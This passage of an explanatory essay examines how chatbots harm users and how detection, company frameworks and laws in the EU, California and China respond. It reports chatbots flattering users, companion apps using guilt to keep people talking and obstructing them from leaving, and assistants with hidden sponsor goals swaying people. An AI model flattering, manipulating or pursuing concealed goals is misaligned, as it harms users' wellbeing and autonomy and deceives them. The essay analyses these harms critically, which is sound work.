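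Real conversations are a better test. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports an audit of 20,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot with a separate classifier for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A second model reviewed the sessions, and clinicians read those that it flagged but the classifier had not. They confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 genuine cases. These were 0.4% of all sessions, a low figure because nearly all sessions contained nothing to detect. The classifier had caught 456 of the sessions that the second model flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, it missed about 15% of the genuine cases in that group.

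Ash often responded properly even when the classifier failed. Clinicians also read 600 random sessions and found six with genuine signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given the user crisis resources in all six. The audit's upper estimate for complete failures is about 0.5% of sessions, but this is again a share of all sessions, not just those involving a crisis. A chatbot that failed in one crisis out of four would still handle all six properly about 18% of the time.

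AI systems are also fairly consistent about what counts as a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three AI judges assessed 3,000 cases and disagreed in only 6.8% of them about whether a crisis was present. They disagreed more about how well the chatbot had handled it. All three could still miss the same hints, so their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate. The project's own smaller judge caught 92% of crises and tended to err towards false alarms. It runs locally, so an organisation could use it without sending private conversations to another company.

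### Alerts for parents

Detecting a crisis helps only if someone responds in time. If an adult has linked their account to their teenager's, ChatGPT can notify the adult of possible serious self-harm by the teenager. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company's system and trained reviewers look for the signs, and the company shares only what is needed to protect the teenager.

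The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested these alerts in 2026 by posing as teenagers. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, none of which triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics did. ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have.

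OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early (凤凰网 [iFeng], *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). The institute answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but a parent who links an account out of worry is unlikely to expect several hours without them.

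If alerts depend on weeks of history, as the institute suspects, that would help reduce false alarms, since a single bad evening would not trigger a message to a parent. But an alert would come too late for a teenager who first mentions suicide hours before an attempt.

### Estimating age

Age is easier to estimate than suicide risk, partly because being under 18 is common. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's system uses a person's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for teenagers. Since August 2026, these protections have included automatic placement in a teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

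OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Sherwood News. The Decoder puts the number of minors who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so a 12% error rate would leave about 12 million without the protections. The system may have improved since, but when the Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults, none switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

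Mistaking an adult for a minor is less serious than the reverse. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode. They can get out by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company, which some consider an invasion of privacy. If 10% of users are minors, and the system catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults (an invented figure), about two thirds of the people it flags would be minors, a far higher share of correct flags than in the suicide example.

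Age is only a rough guide to risk, however. Most teenagers will not be seriously harmed, and many of the people in the worst cases, including Tom Millar and Stein-Erik Soelberg, were adults.

### The cost of false alarms

Human reviewers could remove many false alarms. But if a company ran the test from the first row of the table on a billion users every week, it would flag about 51 million people each time. Spending five minutes on each person would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

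Review also means that strangers read people's most private conversations, including those flagged by mistake. Software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the ones to flag. Many users might accept automatic scanning that only changes the chatbot's next reply, but object to an employee reading about their marriage or a company keeping a permanent record that they once seemed suicidal.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. In the first row of the table, there are about 55 false alarms for every person at risk. A company that responds by asking "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" bothers 55 people slightly to reach one who may need help, which seems worthwhile. If it sends the police to all 56 homes, it could frighten or endanger many people who were never at risk. Telling a teenager's parents falls somewhere in between. It could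 save the teenager's life, but it could also make things worse if the parents are the cause of the distress.

False alarms can also make detection harder. Someone who gets a helpline number every time they mention feeling low may learn to ignore it. If people hear that a remark about suicide could reach their parents or the police, some will stop confiding in chatbots, leaving no warning signs to detect. A few might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but those with nobody else to tell would lose whatever comfort the conversations gave them.

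## What can developers and lawmakers do if outcomes cannot be foreseen?

A company can prevent some harm without knowing which users are at risk. For example, it can stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide, which is dangerous whoever the user is. Other safeguards require more knowledge. The table compares four possible responses to harmful persuasion.

| Response | Example | What its makers need to know in advance | What it tends to miss |
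|---|---|---|---|
| Ban harmful content | A chatbot may not encourage self-harm | Which messages are bad for nearly everyone | Ordinary advice that hurts a few people |
| Limit manipulative methods | A companion may not use guilt to keep someone talking | Which tactics are manipulative and how to spot them | Harm from honest advice |
| Protect certain groups or settings | No virtual partners for children | Which groups are at risk and who belongs to them | Vulnerable people outside those groups |
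| Watch for harm after release | A company withdraws an update that flatters users | What harm would look like in the data | The first people to suffer, and harm that leaves no trace |

### The case for limiting methods

Content bans were already common when El-Sayed and colleagues wrote in 2024, and they wanted developers to add limits on manipulative methods. They give five reasons:

1. Chatbots can adapt to a user and influence them in small steps over a long time, so much of what is new about AI persuasion lies in the process.
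2. People agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is harmful.
3. Developers can start work on a model's messages immediately, whereas what later happens to a user has many other causes.
4. Manipulation leaves people less able to choose well, so reducing it could prevent many bad outcomes at their source.
5. Technology companies had concentrated on outcomes and neglected the process.

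The third reason has held up fairly well. Akbulut's team could count manipulative cues without waiting for anyone to be harmed, though their detector was unreliable on borderline cases. The fifth reason is weaker now than it was in 2024, because lawmakers and some companies have begun to write rules about manipulation.

The fourth reason is the most doubtful. Akbulut and colleagues point out that if manipulative behaviour reliably predicted its effects, developers could use it to estimate a model's impact before release. But in their study's conversations about policy, the model that used manipulative cues more than three times as often was not detectably more persuasive. A developer who halves the number of guilt trips therefore can't assume that the harm will also halve.

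Defenders of limits on methods can reply that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. A chatbot that invents a danger to sell someone insurance has treated them badly even if they don't believe it. This is a good reason to forbid the tactic, but it helps less in deciding how much effort to devote to failed attempts when the same effort could prevent someone from losing their savings.

A rule against giving assistants hidden goals, such as secret instructions to favour a sponsor, might prevent more harm than a list of forbidden tactics. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, agents with a hidden goal swayed people about as much without a list of psychological tactics as with one. Inspectors could check compliance by reading the assistant's instructions, though a company could evade this check by training the goal into the model.

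Even if developers and lawmakers could prevent all manipulation, honest advice could still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses a private jet because of a model's accurate information about its speed. The user may be happy with the choice, but the flight pollutes more than a train or an ordinary flight would.

### How developers could reduce manipulation

The simplest method that El-Sayed and colleagues propose is a written instruction telling the model to be neutral or to avoid particular tactics. This takes little effort, but they warn that it can be fragile and that it is often unclear why an instruction works or fails. The best evidence that it can work comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that an accuracy rule made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

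Developers can also train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise manipulation. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A developer could use one to block a manipulative reply before the user sees it, or to penalise such replies during training. El-Sayed and colleagues showed that this was technically feasible, but left later researchers to test whether it protects users.

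One weakness of training on human ratings is that the raters can be persuaded too. Other AI systems could help by pointing out manipulation the raters missed. Researchers could also look for manipulation in the model's internal workings, so that they wouldn't have to judge messages that might persuade them. But they still struggle to interpret systems with many billions of parameters.

### What the European Union prohibits

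The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. A company or other body places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
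4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over the conditions' interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

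In the guidelines, "purposefully" covers manipulation that a system learns from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it. The guidelines exclude incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. They treat a model's accidental false statements similarly, but are stricter about systems for sensitive uses such as health, education and elections.

For the third condition, authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can instead consider its effect on a specific individual. This matters for chatbots because a message written for one person might be very effective on them even if it would leave most people unmoved.

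Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require an impaired ability to make informed decisions, because the guidelines treat these people as already less able to protect themselves. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a vulnerability, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) therefore mainly protects people whose vulnerability comes from fairly stable traits, and would not cover someone who is vulnerable only because of a recent breakup.

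### What makes harm "significant"?

The Act does not define significant harm. According to the guidelines, authorities should consider the harm's severity, context, scale and intensity, any cumulative effects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the victims are. Serious injury would qualify, but bruises or temporary discomfort normally would not. Harm that is tolerable for most adults may be significant for a child.

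The significant-harm test leaves out a lot of manipulation. Companion apps that hinted they had one more thing to say kept people talking for about a minute and a half after the users had said goodbye. That is manipulative, but losing a minute and a half is hardly significant harm. Even if a million users lost that time, the test might not be met, because the guidelines call for the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure smaller effects, partly because minor harm to many individuals could add up to serious harm to society.

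The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Article 5 would therefore be hard to apply to a chatbot that slightly shifted many votes, or got people to reveal harmless-looking facts about themselves, unless the chatbot also caused one of these harms.

The ban can apply before any harm has happened. Authorities ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. In one of the guidelines' examples, a wellbeing chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the company could reasonably expect that "certain users" would follow this advice and suffer, for instance, a heart attack.

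The company does not need to know which users will be harmed, which addresses much of the worry about unpredictable outcomes. But the guidelines don't hold a company responsible for harm caused by outside events it could not have known about, such as a personal crisis that leads to a user's depression.

Many cases will fall between these two examples. A company with a billion users can be sure that some of them have eating disorders, so it could hardly call a relapse unforeseeable. But if its chatbot gave standard, accurate advice about calories, Article 5(1)(a) would not apply however bad the outcome, because the chatbot would not have used a manipulative technique.

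### Would the ban have covered Tom Millar?

Suppose Tom Millar, the former prison officer whose physics theories ChatGPT praised, had lived in Dublin instead of Canada. His case would easily meet the first condition, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT in the EU. It would also easily meet the test of significant harm, because he lost his savings and ended up in a psychiatric ward.

The second condition is harder. Flattery that a model learned from human feedback can count as a manipulative technique even if nobody at OpenAI wanted it. The company could reply that the flattery was incidental and that it withdrew the update within weeks. An authority would have to decide whether OpenAI took suitable precautions before releasing the update, and why Millar's conversations remained harmful after it was withdrawn.

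The third condition requires evidence that the praise impaired his judgement and changed what he did. His transcripts could show that he announced a plan, that ChatGPT encouraged it and that he then spent the money. They could not show what he would have done without ChatGPT, but the guidelines require only a plausible link. OpenAI would also find it harder to call such harm unforeseeable today than in April 2025, because many similar cases have come to light since.

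Article 5(1)(b) might apply as well. Millar first used ChatGPT for a compensation case over post-traumatic stress disorder, and a long-term mental impairment can count as a disability. But an authority would have to show that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to this condition, and it might not be enough to show that it flattered him as it flattered other users.

My reading of the case is necessarily uncertain, but the amount of harm would probably be the least disputed part of it.

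### The EU code and companies' own frameworks

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models in 2025. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code mainly concerns models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release also have to cover the process of manipulation, because a developer can then observe a model's behaviour but not its effects on the public.

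Three leading developers have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to testing for severe risks.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of this work, and Google published some of the results in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

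OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it as one of four main risks. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. However, OpenAI has also signed the EU code, so it must still assess manipulation.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in its October 2024 framework, saying it did not yet understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it. Its constitution for Claude does limit methods of persuasion. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

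A threshold for severe harm might stop a company from releasing a model that could sway a whole country, but it would not protect one person whose companion app makes them feel guilty for leaving. A rule about everyday conduct covers that person, but protects them only as far as the model follows it.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California and China have both passed laws aimed at chatbots that form relationships with users. California's first, SB 243, dates from October 2025. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive state law on the subject. Companies must disclose that the companion is a chatbot and have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. People injured because a company broke the law can sue, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243*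 (2025).

In September 2026 the governor signed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents and could be liable if it fails to act. OpenAI supported the law.

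China's rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, go further in regulating methods, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies may not cater to users excessively, encourage emotional dependence, or manipulate users' emotions to get them to make unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. If a chatbot detects a threat to someone's life or a major loss of property, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

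The same rules ban content that harms "national honor" or violates "socialist core values". A government can therefore use a law against manipulation to control political speech, which is a reason to define manipulation narrowly.

The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though the authorities can order a company to stop providing the service, which would cost a large company far more.

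Both countries single out minors, and China also requires extra guidance for elderly users. A Chinese law article by 董 and 汪 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticises the Chinese rules for using too simple a test of vulnerability and proposes adding mental condition to it. That would cover more of the people in the gravest cases, many of whom were adults. But companies can check age more easily than mental condition, and asking every user about their mental health would create very sensitive records.

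The definition of a companion is another weak point. China's rules exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as question-answering tools and work assistants. Yet most of the British adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they used AI for emotional support were using general-purpose chatbots. People can start to use a work assistant as a companion without its maker changing anything.

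### Do the required protections work?

Laws in California, China and the EU require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. This should help people who would otherwise think they were texting a human, although criminals running romance scams will ignore the rule. But disclosure probably does little to make an AI less persuasive. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice had about the same effect whether people thought it came from a human or an AI. Participants in Kirk's trial became attached to the AI even though they knew it was a machine.

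More specific labels may do slightly better. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made people much better at spotting the promoted books, but only slightly less likely, if at all, to choose one.

SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, according to Particle.news' *California Enacts First Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots to Protect Minors*. China requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use when someone shows signs of dependence. Many people who become attached to a chatbot would never use it long enough to see a reminder, since Kirk's participants became attached in a few minutes a day. Millar, who used a chatbot for up to 16 hours a day, could have seen as many as eight of China's reminders daily, but it is unclear whether they would have interrupted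 his delusion.

China's rule on leaving has firmer support. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues showed that companion apps often obstruct users in this way and that doing so keeps people talking. One of the six apps they tested never did this, so compliance is possible. An inspector could check compliance by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times, as the researchers did, and would not need to know anything about the user.

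Alerts to parents or emergency contacts depend on detecting a crisis in time. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT, no new account triggered an alert, so a legal duty to send alerts will probably achieve little unless detection improves. SB 1119 makes companies liable for failing to act, which gives them a reason to improve detection. It may also encourage them to send many more false alarms, since a needless message to a parent is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed crisis.

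### Learning from harm after release

Watching for harm requires the least foresight, but a company can respond only after somebody has been hurt. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within weeks, but by then Millar had already begun to believe in his discoveries. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for users to report manipulation. These would help people who notice that something is wrong, but someone in the middle of a delusion may see no reason to complain.

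Companies could learn much more by releasing changes to a random selection of users first. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a warmer chatbot personality raised this to 0.165%, a company would need, by a standard calculation, about 1.1 million users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could run a trial that large, but it would involve only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's users.

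Such a comparison would not identify the people harmed, and it would raise questions about consent. But companies already change their models for everyone at once, which exposes more people to the risk and leaves no comparison group. The comparison would still work if many of the detected signs were false alarms, as long as false alarms were equally common in both groups, though they would make a real effect harder to see.

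Starting in July 2027, California's annual reports will describe how companies detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and the state will publish data from the reports. Counts of detected crises can't show whether a chatbot caused any of them or whether the response helped. To find out, lawmakers could also require companies to publish the results of randomised comparisons.
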